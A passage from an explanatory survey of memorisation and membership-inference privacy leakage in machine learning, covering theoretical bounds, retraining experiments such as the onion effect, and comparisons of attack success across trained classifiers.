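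The number of combinations grows quickly. A thousand once-seen features form almost 500,000 pairs, nearly all of them absent from the training data.

Zhou and colleagues then trained neural networks to predict the sum of three handwritten digits from their images. They made 9 the rarest digit in training and tested on triples that included a 9, most of which the network had never seen. A network that processed each digit separately and then combined the results did well, while one that took in all three images at once did much worse. They also added handwritten characters from other alphabets in a further test, with only one training example of each. The network that processed images separately could handle new inputs containing two of these characters, but only if it had memorised its training data. Strong weight decay, which penalises large weights and discourages memorisation, made it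 significantly worse.

These results show that memorisation can improve accuracy, but not that every accurate learner must memorise. The benefit is largest when rare combinations are more common in the test data than in the training data.

### Convex problems, where the exposed records can be counted

Feldman's results concern labels and those of Brown and colleagues concern bits of information, so neither directly gives the number of training records an attacker could identify. To study that number, theorists have used *stochastic convex optimisation*, a standard simplified model of training.

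The learner chooses a vector $\theta$ of $d$ numbers from a convex set, which is one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Each record $z$ assigns the vector a loss $f(\theta, z)$ that is convex in $\theta$, so any local minimum is also a global one. The records are independent draws from an unknown distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the learner wants a low expected loss on a new draw. Its *excess risk* is

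$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[f(\theta, z)\right] - \min_{\theta'}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[f(\theta', z)\right]$$

The set has a limited size, and the loss can't change faster than a fixed rate as $\theta$ moves. Linear and logistic regression fit this description when their weights and data are bounded, but deep neural networks don't, because their loss isn't convex in the weights. Excess risk measures performance on new data, so it corresponds to held-out accuracy rather than the generalisation gap.

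In *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) prove that a learner cannot solve some of these problems without exposing its training records. In their main example, the learner chooses a vector $\theta$ of length at most 1, and its loss on a record $z$ is $-\langle\theta, z\rangle$, the negative of their inner product. Each of a record's $d$ entries is either $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$, with one sign slightly more likely than the other. The learner has to work out these biases and point $\theta$ in their direction.

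The attack is easiest to see with a learner that averages its training records and rescales the result to length 1. When the leans are faint and $d$ is large, the records are nearly at right angles to one another. The inner product of $\theta$ with each training record is then about $1/\sqrt{n}$, while its inner product with a new record is close to zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For 10,000 records and a million dimensions, members score about 0.01 and non-members score 0 with a standard deviation of 0.001, so a threshold on the loss classifies nearly everyone correctly. With only 100 dimensions, the standard deviation would be 0.1, and the 0.01 difference would be too small to detect.

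The theorem covers every learning method, not only averaging. For every learner that achieves excess risk $\alpha$, there is a data distribution on which an attacker can identify at least a constant times $1/\alpha^2$ training records while rarely mistaking a new record for one of them. The best learners need about $1/\alpha^2$ records to achieve that risk, so a learner that uses no more data than it needs exposes a constant fraction of it. If the loss is *strongly convex*, meaning it curves upwards at some minimum rate in every direction, both numbers fall to about $1/\alpha$, so the fraction is still constant.

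Attias and colleagues also measure exposure with *conditional mutual information*. A coin toss decides which record in each of $n$ pairs goes into the training set, and the measure is how much the trained model reveals about the tosses to someone who can see all the pairs. It can't exceed one bit per pair, so a single heavily memorised record can't inflate the total. For learners with excess risk $\alpha$, this measure is also at least a constant times $1/\alpha^2$ on the worst distribution.

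### The threshold between privacy and exposure

These lower bounds don't determine how much accuracy a learner must give up to avoid exposing anyone. Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025) come close to locating the level of accuracy at which exposure becomes unavoidable in *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization*. They call $m$ of the $n$ training records *traceable* if a test flags a randomly chosen training record with probability at least $m/n$ (the true-positive rate of membership inference) and a new record with probability at most $\xi$ (the false-positive rate).

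When the problem measures vectors by their ordinary length, the lowest excess risk that a learner can guarantee on every distribution is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\text{any learner: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{private learner: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon n}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the differential privacy parameter. Voitovych and colleagues prove that there is a problem in which every learner with excess risk between

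$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\sqrt{d}}{n\sqrt{\log(1/\xi)}}$$

has at least a constant times $1/\alpha^2$ traceable records on some distribution.

For $n = 10{,}000$, $d = 1{,}000{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with all unknown constants set to 1, the regimes are as follows.

| Excess risk | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | No learner can guarantee this on every distribution |
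| 0.01 to 0.04 | Every learner exposes about $1/\alpha^2$ records on some distribution: 2,500 at a risk of 0.02, and all 10,000 at 0.01 |
| 0.04 to 0.11 | The theorems don't settle what happens |
| Above 0.11 | A differentially private learner exists |

Halving the excess risk from 0.02 to 0.01 quadruples the number of exposed records. At 0.02, a learner trained on all 10,000 records has used more data than it needs and is guaranteed to expose a quarter of them. A learner that reached the same risk with about 2,500 records would expose a constant fraction of those.

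The paper describes the change as a sharp dichotomy, but it is sharp only up to logarithmic factors. The informal version of the theorem places the exposure threshold below the private rate by a factor of $\log^2 n$ (about 85 for 10,000 records). Taken literally, that would put the threshold at 0.0013 in this example, lower than any learner can reach. The dichotomy describes how the rates grow with $n$ and $d$, and shouldn't be used to predict how a particular model will behave. It also requires $d$ to be much larger than $n$, because otherwise privacy adds little to the excess risk.

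Similar results hold for some other measures of a vector's size, called $\ell_p$ norms (ordinary length is the case $p = 2$). The same rates apply for $p$ between 1 and 2. At $p = 1$, a learner that is slightly more accurate still exposes a constant fraction of its sample. For $p$ above 2, accurate learners must also expose about as many records as they need, but nobody has determined the best risk that a private learner can achieve, so the split between privacy and exposure may be less sharp.

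### Classification can avoid mass exposure

Voitovych and colleagues also show that the split fails for a large group of classification problems, those with a bounded *VC dimension*. The VC dimension of a set of classifiers is the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. For example, rules that label a number positive if it is above some threshold have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single number either label, but they can never label the lower of two numbers positive and the higher one negative.

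For a class with VC dimension $v$, a suitable learner limits the number of traceable records to about $v\log^2 n$. For threshold rules the limit is a constant, even though no differentially private learner exists for them on an infinite range of numbers. A learner can therefore be more accurate than any private one without exposing many records. In the convex problems with $p$ between 1 and 2, however, learners that are clearly more accurate than any private one must expose many records.

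Thresholds leak so little because a learner can place its threshold at the lowest positive training example and ignore everything else. The model then depends on one record, and the other 9,999 could change in many ways without affecting it. The person behind that record is exposed, which is enough to violate differential privacy, but the others are not. By contrast, Attias and colleagues prove that no accurate learner for their convex problems can base its output on a small, fixed number of training records.

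Feldman's theorem is also about classification, but it doesn't conflict with this result. His model requires labels that are hard to predict from the other records, which can happen when the VC dimension is larger than $n$. If $n$ is much larger than the VC dimension, the rest of the training set determines most labels, so there is little left to memorise. Whether a real problem requires memorisation therefore depends on how much structure its rare records share with the common ones. The VC dimension of a neural network is usually too large to help us judge this.

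The convex results also concern worst-case distributions. They show that every learner exposes its training records on some distribution, but not how it would behave on a typical one. Feldman's theorem instead averages over randomly generated problems, although it still requires a long tail.

### The reply from lossy compression

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, argue that memorisation isn't necessary for good generalisation, even in the main convex example of Attias and colleagues. They take the output of any learner and compress it:

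1. Multiply the vector by a random matrix that shrinks it from $d$ numbers to a few thousand. In one version the number is $500\,r\log n$, or about 4,600 for 10,000 records and $r = 1$.
2. Add noise to the shortened vector.
3. Use the same matrix to expand the result back to $d$ numbers.

The expected generalisation gap of the compressed model differs from that of the original by an amount that shrinks like $n^{-r}$. But an attacker can no longer identify a constant fraction of the training records without also mislabelling many new records as training records, even if they know the matrix. This holds for every data distribution.

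"Good generalisation" in this theorem means a small gap between training and test error, but the claim it answers is about excess risk. A model that ignores its training data has no gap and leaks nothing about that data, but it may be useless. Preserving a small gap therefore doesn't by itself show that an accurate learner can avoid memorisation.

Sefidgaran and colleagues prove a second theorem in which compression preserves the expected loss on new data, but the choice of matrix then depends on the data distribution, which a learner doesn't have access to. The theorem shows that a suitable compressed model exists for each distribution, but it doesn't provide one method that works for all of them.

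The two results also differ in what the learner may output. The original problem limits $\theta$ to length 1. When $d$ is as large as the published proof of Attias and colleagues requires, roughly $n^4\log n$, the expected squared length of the compressed vector grows at least as fast as $n^3$. This extra length is mostly random, and it hides the correlation with training records that the attacker relies on. Sefidgaran and colleagues acknowledge that their model falls outside the conditions of the earlier theorem and that the two results don't contradict each other. Attias and colleagues also prove their information bound for learners that may ignore the length limit, so there are convex problems where removing the limit doesn't avoid the bound.

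The most general part of the reply applies to any learning problem. If the conditional mutual information grows more slowly than $n$, an attacker who flags a fixed share of the training records must also flag many new ones. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) sharpens this result. If an attack flags at least 3,000 of 10,000 training records half the time, then for large $n$ it must also flag almost 3,000 of 10,000 new records about half the time, so a flag is little evidence that a record was in the training set. This rules out exposing a fixed share of the training set, but a model that meets the condition can still expose a smaller group. For example, if the number of identifiable people grows like $\sqrt{n}$, 100 people in a training set of 10,000 could be at risk.

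## Retraining with records removed

Feldman's theorem applies to data with a long tail of rare kinds, but it can't show whether real photographs or web pages are like that. To find out, researchers use the same method that estimates memorisation scores, comparing models whose random subset of the data included a record with models whose subset didn't. These models also show how much a training record $i$ affects a test record $j$:

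$$\text{influence}(i \to j) = \Pr\big(f_{\text{with } i}(x_j) = y_j\big) - \Pr\big(f_{\text{without } i}(x_j) = y_j\big)$$

The memorisation score is the influence of a record on itself.

The design works like a randomised drug trial. A single model may be very confident about an image because it trained on the image or because the image is easy. Here a random draw decides which models train on the image, so those that do and those that don't have no other systematic difference. Any difference between the two groups' averages comes from training on the image or from chance, and using more models reduces the role of chance.

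For each CIFAR-100 image, Feldman and Zhang had about 2,800 models trained with it and 1,200 trained without it, so the standard error of a score is at most 0.017. Each model took about four hours on one graphics processor (GPU), for a total of roughly 16,000 GPU-hours. The 2,000 ImageNet models each took about 50 hours on eight GPUs, or around 800,000 GPU-hours altogether.

Shortcuts to full retraining can fail badly. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer of the network, the process was 720 times faster but found just 38 CIFAR-100 images with a score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for full retraining. This happened because the earlier layers had already trained on every image, including the ones supposedly left out. *TRAP* (2026) shows that even a single pair of models gives an unbiased but noisy estimate for language models. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization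 and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids retraining by using the model's loss on unseen strings that are about as common as the training string. This is easiest when the experimenter knows the distribution the strings come from.

Faster training also reduces the compute needed for retraining. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) trained 200,000 image classifiers in 16 GPU-seconds each, or about 1,000 GPU-hours in total.

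### What memorised images contribute to accuracy

About 36% of CIFAR-100 training images had a memorisation score above 0.25, and about 32% of ImageNet images scored 0.3 or more. On MNIST, where the images vary little and each digit has thousands of examples, few images had high scores.

Feldman and Zhang then removed the high-scoring images and retrained. On ImageNet, removing the top 32% reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, from 73% to about 70%. Removing the same number of random images, which would have included about a third of the memorised ones, reduced it by about 2.6 points. The memorised images therefore contributed only about 0.8 points more than random ones.

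The 3.4 points measure only what this particular group of images contributed to accuracy. The retrained models could still memorise the remaining images, so the experiment does not measure how much accuracy is lost when memorisation is prevented.

A more direct test of the long-tail theory is to look for individual training images that help a model classify individual test images. Feldman and Zhang listed all same-class pairs in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

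| Dataset | Pairs | Test images in these pairs | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.3% of the test set) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.9%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.9%) | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depended on one training image, as the theory predicts. When Feldman and Zhang removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, which make up at most 2% of the training set, test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 paired test images fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Models trained without a random 30% of the training set lost about 3.8 points.

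This result probably overstates how much those particular images matter. Feldman and Zhang chose them for their effect on the same test images they then used to measure the loss. In a fresh test set, many of those training images would have no match, and other rare ones would. Some pairs are also artefacts of how the datasets were built. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, but they made up less than a fifth of all pairs. Most of the others were different photographs that clearly looked alike.

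Later work on text found an effect in the same direction. Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, studied sentiment classification, topic classification and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They scored memorisation without retraining, by estimating from a single model how its prediction for a record would change if that record counted slightly less in training. On all three tasks, removing the most memorised records reduced accuracy markedly more than removing random ones. The memorised records also tended to be unusual. In the most memorised tenth of negative film reviews, 36% of phrases were positive, compared with 23% across all negative reviews.

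Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023), in *Memorisation Cartography*, used the subset design for machine translation, with 40 models and a million sentence pairs for each of five languages. They retrained with groups of English–Dutch pairs removed and found that the groups with higher memorisation scores generally contributed most to translation quality. Neither paper repeats the measurement on images, so the evidence for the 0.8-point difference on ImageNet is still the original experiment, which used only five training runs per setting.

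*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that the Feldman–Zhang score measures generalisation rather than memorisation. It recomputes the CIFAR-100 scores and finds no correlation with how well a network can learn random labels attached to the same images. Its description of the score is reasonable, because when a classifier gets every training image right, an image's score is one minus the accuracy of the models that never saw it. The score therefore shows how poorly the rest of the data predict that image's label. But the removal results don't depend on what we call the score, since they compare test accuracy before and after retraining.

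### Removing exposed records exposes others

If a small share of records accounts for most of the leakage, deleting those records might reduce it. Carlini and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They used LiRA to rank all 50,000 training images by how easily an attacker could identify them as members, deleted the 5,000 most exposed, trained new models on the rest and ran LiRA again.

At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, LiRA originally identified 1.5% of members. Among the 45,000 images that Carlini and colleagues planned to keep, it identified only 0.1% of members, so they expected about that rate after the deletion. The actual rate was 0.6%. Each model trained on about half of the images, so the attack found roughly 135 of the remaining members per model instead of the expected 20 or so. They call this the *onion effect*, because removing one layer of exposed records exposes another.

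They ruled out several simple explanations:

- **Noisy scores.** Two separate sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images.
- **Less training data.** Deleting 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 safest, left the attack about as successful as before.
- **Spare capacity.** A network might use the room freed by the deleted images to memorise others. But when Carlini and colleagues filled that room with 5,000 randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100, the remaining images were still exposed.
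- **Duplicates.** The effect persisted after they removed 5,275 duplicate images.

One explanation is that an unusual record makes it harder to tell whether a similar one was in the training set. Suppose a dataset has two photographs of three-wheeled trucks. A model trained on only one of them may still recognise the other, so an attacker who sees the model recognise a photograph learns little about whether it was in the training set. If someone deletes the first photograph, the second becomes the only one of its kind, and the model's behaviour on it then depends heavily on whether it was used in training.

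Carlini and colleagues took ten images that had become much easier to attack. Deleting all 5,000 exposed images had raised the average membership advantage on these ten from 0.42 to 0.80. Deleting just 25 images, chosen separately for each of the ten, produced more than half of that increase. For ten random images, the same procedure raised the advantage only from 0.34 to 0.42.

Deletion protects the people whose records are removed. The attack was also less successful on the remaining records than it had been on average across all records before the deletion, and accuracy fell by no more than two points. But the remaining records aren't as safe as their earlier scores suggest. If the people most at risk ask a company to delete their data, the company may expose others by complying. Someone could exploit this by requesting the deletion of records whose presence protects a chosen target.

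A privacy audit applies only to the dataset the model was trained on. Carlini and colleagues took ten images that were initially safe, with an attacker's advantage below 0.02, and deleted 25 chosen images for each. The average advantage rose to 0.14. The survey *SoK* (2023) adds that an audit finds only the records that are most exposed before any are removed. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its guarantee holds for every dataset, including what remains after a deletion.

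Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found a similar effect in language models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted real email addresses, each appearing once. They then gave the model 25,000 prompts, removed from the training data every address it reproduced, and fine-tuned the original model again. The retrained model reproduced addresses that the previous one had not. The same prompts stopped producing addresses only after four rounds of removal, and other prompts might still have produced some.

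The models retrained after a removal revealed more distinct addresses than five models retrained on the full data, so chance differences between training runs didn't explain the newly exposed addresses. These addresses were already relatively predictable to the first model, so they were probably close to being extractable from the start.

Unlike in the image experiments, removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed some that had not been exposed before. In 41 of 45 comparisons, adding addresses to the training set led the model to reveal more of those already in it. People who stay in a dataset can therefore become more exposed when others leave or join.

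### Which documents language models memorise

In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the subset design to news articles, general web pages and Wikipedia. For each collection, they trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of roughly two million documents. Their version of the memorisation score, *counterfactual memorisation*, uses the share of a document's tokens that models predict correctly.

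The highest scores went to text with an unusual form, such as passages in capital letters, tables, lists and documents that mix languages. An old press report in capitals scored 0.65, and a soup recipe scored 0.58. News stories about specific events tended to come next, and a report on a Texas student's suspension scored 0.28. Notices about stock options scored about 0.04; they repeat the same template with different company names and prices.

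Some of the hardest documents also had low scores, because even the models that trained on them couldn't predict them well. A low score can therefore mean that a document was easy to predict even without training on it, or that the model failed to learn it.

A low score can also mean that the document has copies. Suppose a document appears ten times and each model trains on a random quarter of the data. A model that lacks one copy still has about a 92% chance of having trained on at least one of the others, so leaving out that copy makes little difference. Among news articles with near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found that scores fell as the number of copies rose, with a correlation of −0.39. But models are more likely to reproduce text that is repeated in their training data, which makes it easier to extract. If a person's address appears on fifty web pages, every page could have a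 low score even though the address is easy to expose.

The scores are better evidence of which documents models tend to memorise than of how much a released model memorises. Zhang and colleagues trained their models for 60 passes through the data. The models began to overfit after about five passes, and memorisation increased throughout training. Developers usually train large language models for far fewer passes.

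### How much of the memorisation is useful

A memorisation score can't distinguish a correctly labelled photograph of a rare bird from a photograph of a cat labelled "truck". To tell them apart, we need to know whether training on the image helps the model classify other images. Feldman and Zhang looked at images with scores near 1 and found a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled ones, but didn't count each kind.

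The influence results give a minimum for the share of memorised images that are useful. At most 1,015 of the 18,099 memorised CIFAR-100 images, or 6%, had a clear effect on a particular test image. On ImageNet, at most 1,641 of about 410,000 did, or 0.4%. The true shares must be higher, because a useful image may have had no match in the test set. A type of image that occurs once in every 50,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing among CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images.

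We can roughly correct for this. If all 18,099 memorised images came from kinds that common, about 3,300 should have had a match, but Feldman and Zhang found about 1,000. This suggests that around a third were useful in this sense. The same calculation for ImageNet gives about a tenth. Near-duplicates inflate both figures and influences below the 0.15 cut-off reduce them, so they are only a guide. They fit Feldman's argument that a learner has to memorise many useless records to get the benefit of the useful ones.

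In text, the worst noise may account for less of the memorisation. Dankers and colleagues found that translation models barely learned the noisiest sentence pairs, even after 100 passes through the data. One pair matched "She's not a child anymore" with a German sentence about Matthew spoiling a child. The models more easily memorised pairs with small errors, such as a Dutch translation of "Is this a hunting game?" that left out the word for hunting. A translation model has to store a whole sentence to fit a mistake, while an image classifier only has to store one of 100 labels.

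Very high memorisation scores can indicate text of little use. Zhang and colleagues found that a document's greatest influence on any held-out document generally rose with its memorisation score, but dropped once the score passed 0.4. They suggest that many of the documents above that score are low-quality text, though some may contain useful information that the held-out set didn't test. The strongest influences were between nearly identical documents, including one article stored under two versions of the same web address. Memorising such documents, like memorising the near-duplicate photographs, improves a test score without showing that the model can handle new material.

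Memorised records can also both help and harm the same model. When Dankers and colleagues inserted one extra token into a sentence, the translation sometimes became unrelated to the original. This happened more often for training sentences with high memorisation scores, which were also among the most valuable for overall translation quality.

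## Attacks compared across many trained classifiers

To find out why some models leak more than others, researchers train many models in different ways, run the same attack on each, and look for what the easily attacked models have in common. The obvious candidates are the generalisation gap and held-out accuracy, and published comparisons disagree about which matters more.

### Exposed records in models with almost no gap

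Early membership inference attacks on neural networks, such as that of Shokri and colleagues (2017), worked best on heavily overfitted models. This suggested that closing the gap between training and test accuracy would also stop the leakage. In *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018) tested this idea on classifiers with a gap of less than one percentage point. Their datasets were MNIST digits, census records used to predict income, and measurements of breast tumours.

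They attacked only the records that seemed most likely to be exposed:

1. Train reference models on other data from the same population.
2. Run each candidate record through these models and combine their final-layer outputs into a list of numbers describing the record.
3. Keep the record only if very few others have a similar list, so that the target's training set would be expected to contain fewer than 0.1 of them.
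4. Compare the target model's loss on the record with the losses of reference models that never trained on it. Flag the record as a member if a loss that low would occur less than 1% of the time without training on it.

For each dataset, Long and colleagues trained 100 target models and put each record in the training sets of exactly 50.

| Dataset | Candidate records | Records attacked | Members flagged | Non-members flagged |
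|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20,000 | 16 | 591 of 800 | 42 of 800 |
| Census | 20,000 | 13 | 34 of 650 | 12 of 650 |
| Tumours | 200 | 5 | 8 of 250 | 1 of 250 |

The MNIST result is strong because, even with a stricter threshold, the attack flagged 195 of the 800 members and no non-members. The other two results are much weaker, since the attack missed about 95% of members. Together, the results show that a small average gap doesn't protect every record, but they don't show how many records are exposed, because Long and colleagues attacked only 34 of about 40,000.

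They also found that exposure could rise with accuracy while the gap stayed about the same. Training the MNIST network ten times as long raised its test accuracy from 96% to 98%, and the gap was about one point both times. The share of members flagged rose from 6% to 74%, and the precision of the flags rose from 72% to 93%. The comparison isn't exact, because the selection step chose 28 records for the briefly trained network and 16 for the one trained longer.

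Regularisation, which penalises large weights, cut the number of MNIST records selected for attack from 52 to 1 under looser selection rules, without reducing test accuracy. The attack could still identify the remaining record, but the paper gives two different figures, 4% and 34%, for how often it could do so under the strongest penalty.

An attacker may not need to query the model about the target record. Long and colleagues could never confidently identify one census record through direct queries. They then queried the models about 15 artificial records whose predictions tended to change when the target was in the training set. By combining the answers, they identified the target in 7 of the 50 models trained on it, with no false alarms. Blocking queries about the target record would not have stopped this attack.

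### Equal gaps, very different leakage

Four years later, Carlini and colleagues made a broader comparison in the LiRA paper. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with different architectures, sizes, optimisers and kinds of *data augmentation* (training on randomly altered copies of each image), then compared the share of members that LiRA found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

Models with larger gaps between training and test accuracy were generally easier to attack, but some models with identical gaps differed a hundredfold in the attack's true-positive rate. When Carlini and colleagues plotted the same models by test accuracy, they saw a clear trend for more accurate models to be more exposed. Larger networks were also more exposed than smaller ones of the same type, while the choice of optimiser made little difference.

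In a comparison across datasets, the relationship between accuracy and leakage depended on how researchers measured leakage. The CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CIFAR-100 models all had 100% training accuracy, with test accuracies of 90%, 65% and 60%. The attack's average success was higher on models with a larger gap between training and test accuracy. At low false-positive rates, however, the CIFAR-10 models were easier to attack than the ImageNet models, even though their gap was 10 points instead of 35.

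These results don't establish that greater accuracy itself increases privacy leakage, because network size is a likely *confounder*, meaning a factor that affects both. A larger network can be more accurate on new images and also fit its training images more closely. Carlini and colleagues' own augmentation experiment showed the opposite pattern, since models trained with stronger augmentation were harder to attack. Researchers need to hold the architecture fixed to separate the effect of accuracy from that of network size.

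### A thousand models with one architecture

*Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, by Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban, compares attacks on more than 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on similar sets of CIFAR images. In the main experiments, each network trained on 30,000 images, half of the available pool.

They first varied the augmentation. Cropping shifts the image within its frame, mirroring flips it, and cutout blanks out a patch. CIFAR-Policy is a set of alterations that an automated search selected for these images. The last column gives LiRA's true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, where random guessing would also score 0.1%.

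| Augmentation | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Members found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 76.55 | 23.5 | 19.56 |
| Cutout | 99.2 | 76.49 | 22.7 | 9.95 |
| Cutout and mirror | 98.9 | 81.43 | 17.5 | 4.61 |
| Mirror | 98.75 | 72.59 | 26.2 | 4.52 |
| CIFAR-Policy | 99.4 | 80.75 | 18.7 | 2.91 |
| Crop | 95.75 | 84.26 | 11.5 | 0.73 |
| Crop and cutout | 96.81 | 85.29 | 11.5 | 0.63 |
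| Crop, cutout and mirror | 95.35 | 84.16 | 11.2 | 0.54 |
| Crop and mirror | 92.93 | 82.43 | 10.5 | 0.33 |
| All techniques | 94.94 | 89.15 | 5.8 | 0.18 |

Combining all the techniques raised test accuracy by 12.6 points and cut LiRA's true-positive rate by a factor of about 109. With 30,000 members and 30,000 non-members, LiRA would correctly flag about 5,870 members when attacking the unaugmented model and 54 when attacking the fully augmented one, while wrongly flagging 30 non-members in each case.

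Most of this improvement came from cropping, which alone cut the true-positive rate by a factor of 27. Compared with a model trained with both cropping and mirroring, a common recipe for image classifiers, the full set of techniques added almost seven points of accuracy but cut the true-positive rate by less than half. The hundredfold improvement is therefore relative to a model trained without augmentation.

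The gap doesn't explain every row. Mirroring alone widened the gap and reduced test accuracy, yet the attack found less than a quarter as many members. Cutout hardly changed either accuracy or the gap but halved the true-positive rate. One possible reason is that a network trained on altered copies processes the exact original image less often, so its response to that image reveals less about membership.

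Rahmani and colleagues also attacked one network at six points during training to test *early stopping*, which means ending training before the network fits its data as closely as it can.

| Checkpoint | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Members found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9 | 67.4 | 8.5 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 68.3 | 17.7 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 93.6 | 72.3 | 21.3 | 4.60 |
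| 4 | 97.4 | 73.2 | 24.2 | 8.31 |
| 5 | 99.8 | 75.7 | 24.1 | 14.63 |
| 6 | 100 | 76.8 | 23.2 | 18.28 |

Here there was a trade-off between privacy and accuracy. Stopping training at the second checkpoint left the attack little better than guessing, but the network was 8.5 points less accurate than after full training.

The early checkpoints in the table fit Rahmani and colleagues' interpretation that a larger gap makes a model easier to attack, but the later ones do not. From the fourth checkpoint to the sixth, the gap narrowed by a point while the attack's true-positive rate more than doubled. Test accuracy rose by 3.6 points over the same period, as the network fit the last 2.6% of its training images.

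### Why the two comparisons disagree about accuracy

Across all the models, Rahmani and colleagues found that leakage rose clearly with the gap. The attack's true-positive rate varied by up to a factor of ten among models with the same gap, and by up to a factor of 100 among models with the same test accuracy. They conclude that the gap predicts leakage better than test accuracy does, contrary to what the LiRA paper found.

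They suspect that the LiRA paper's models trained on different sets of images, some easier to attack than others. This could matter when comparing datasets, but it is a less convincing explanation for the main disagreement because the LiRA paper's plots cover only CIFAR-10 models. Two random halves of CIFAR-10 are unlikely to differ enough to change average leakage a hundredfold.

A better explanation comes from another of their findings: among models with the same gap, the more accurate ones tended to leak more. Part of the reason is arithmetic:

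$$\text{training accuracy} = \text{test accuracy} + \text{gap}$$

Suppose two models both have a 10-point gap between training and test accuracy. The first, with 85% training accuracy and 75% test accuracy, has left 15% of its training records unfitted. The second, with 100% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy, has fitted every record, including the unusual and mislabelled ones that are easiest to identify. The late checkpoints in the early-stopping table show the same pattern.

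The two papers therefore agree when they compare models with equal gaps. They disagree about how accuracy relates to leakage overall because they varied different things. Many of Carlini and colleagues' models differed in size and architecture, and a more powerful network can be more accurate because it fits more of the data. Rahmani and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and varied the training. Augmentation can raise test accuracy while making the training images harder to fit, so in their experiments accuracy often rose as leakage fell. The correlation between accuracy and leakage in a set of models depends on which kind of change is more common among them.

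### Separating the gap from model size

Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Generalization*, used causal analysis to address this kind of problem. In a small example with two types of network, attack accuracy rose with the generalization gap across all the models, but within each type, models with larger gaps were harder to attack. The overall trend came from the difference between the two types.

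Their main study covered six attacks that predate LiRA, on networks trained with 1,000 or 5,000 images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They drew a graph of which factors could affect which others, based on patterns in the results and on known facts, such as network size being fixed before training. They used the graph to decide which factors to hold constant when estimating the effect of another.

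In one example, moving from the smallest gap to the largest appeared to raise attack accuracy by 47 percentage points. Comparing only networks of the same size lowered the estimate to 30 points. Network size had a total effect of 36 points in the same example. Holding the gap constant would have reduced this estimate to 8 points, but doing so would be a mistake if larger networks leak more partly because their gaps are larger.

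Baluta and colleagues found that attack success was especially influenced by *variance*, which is how much a network's prediction for a given image changes when the network trains on a different random sample of data. Attacks generally worked better when predictions varied a lot on new images but little on training images. For one attack on networks trained with the usual classification loss, variance on new images had an estimated effect of 0.94, compared with 0.30 for the accuracy gap and 0.15 for network size. For networks trained with squared error, the accuracy gap had no estimated effect on the same attack.

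The analysis tested 18 hypotheses from earlier papers about what makes attacks succeed. It supported nine, rejected seven and left two undecided. No single cause explained all six attacks. The fitted graphs also predicted attack accuracy for held-out results, with a correlation above 0.90 in every setup, although the gap alone predicted it almost as well for some attacks.

The estimates depend heavily on the assumed graph. For one attack, the estimated effect of the gap was either 0.12 or 0.68, depending on whether Baluta and colleagues assumed that the distance between the average outputs for members and non-members directly affects the attack. They also measured only average attack accuracy. Their analysis is good evidence that a simple correlation with the gap can mislead, but the effect sizes may be different for LiRA at low false-positive rates.

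### More examples per class, and wrong labels

The training data also affect leakage. In *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers pre-trained on a large general dataset and then fine-tuned for a new task. They found that exposure fell steadily as the number of training examples per class increased. The most exposed records also became safer, but protecting them adequately would take a very large dataset. This fits the linear-regression results of Dorseuil and colleagues, in which each record has less influence when many others constrain the same prediction.

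Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, studied the effect of task complexity by grouping CIFAR-100's 100 classes into 20 broader ones. This also gave each class five times as many examples without changing any images. With the broader labels, the accuracy of their best attack fell from 82% to 75%, and its true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives fell from 8.9% to 0.5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the attacker learns less because the model outputs fewer numbers. The broader task is also easier, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of examples per class.

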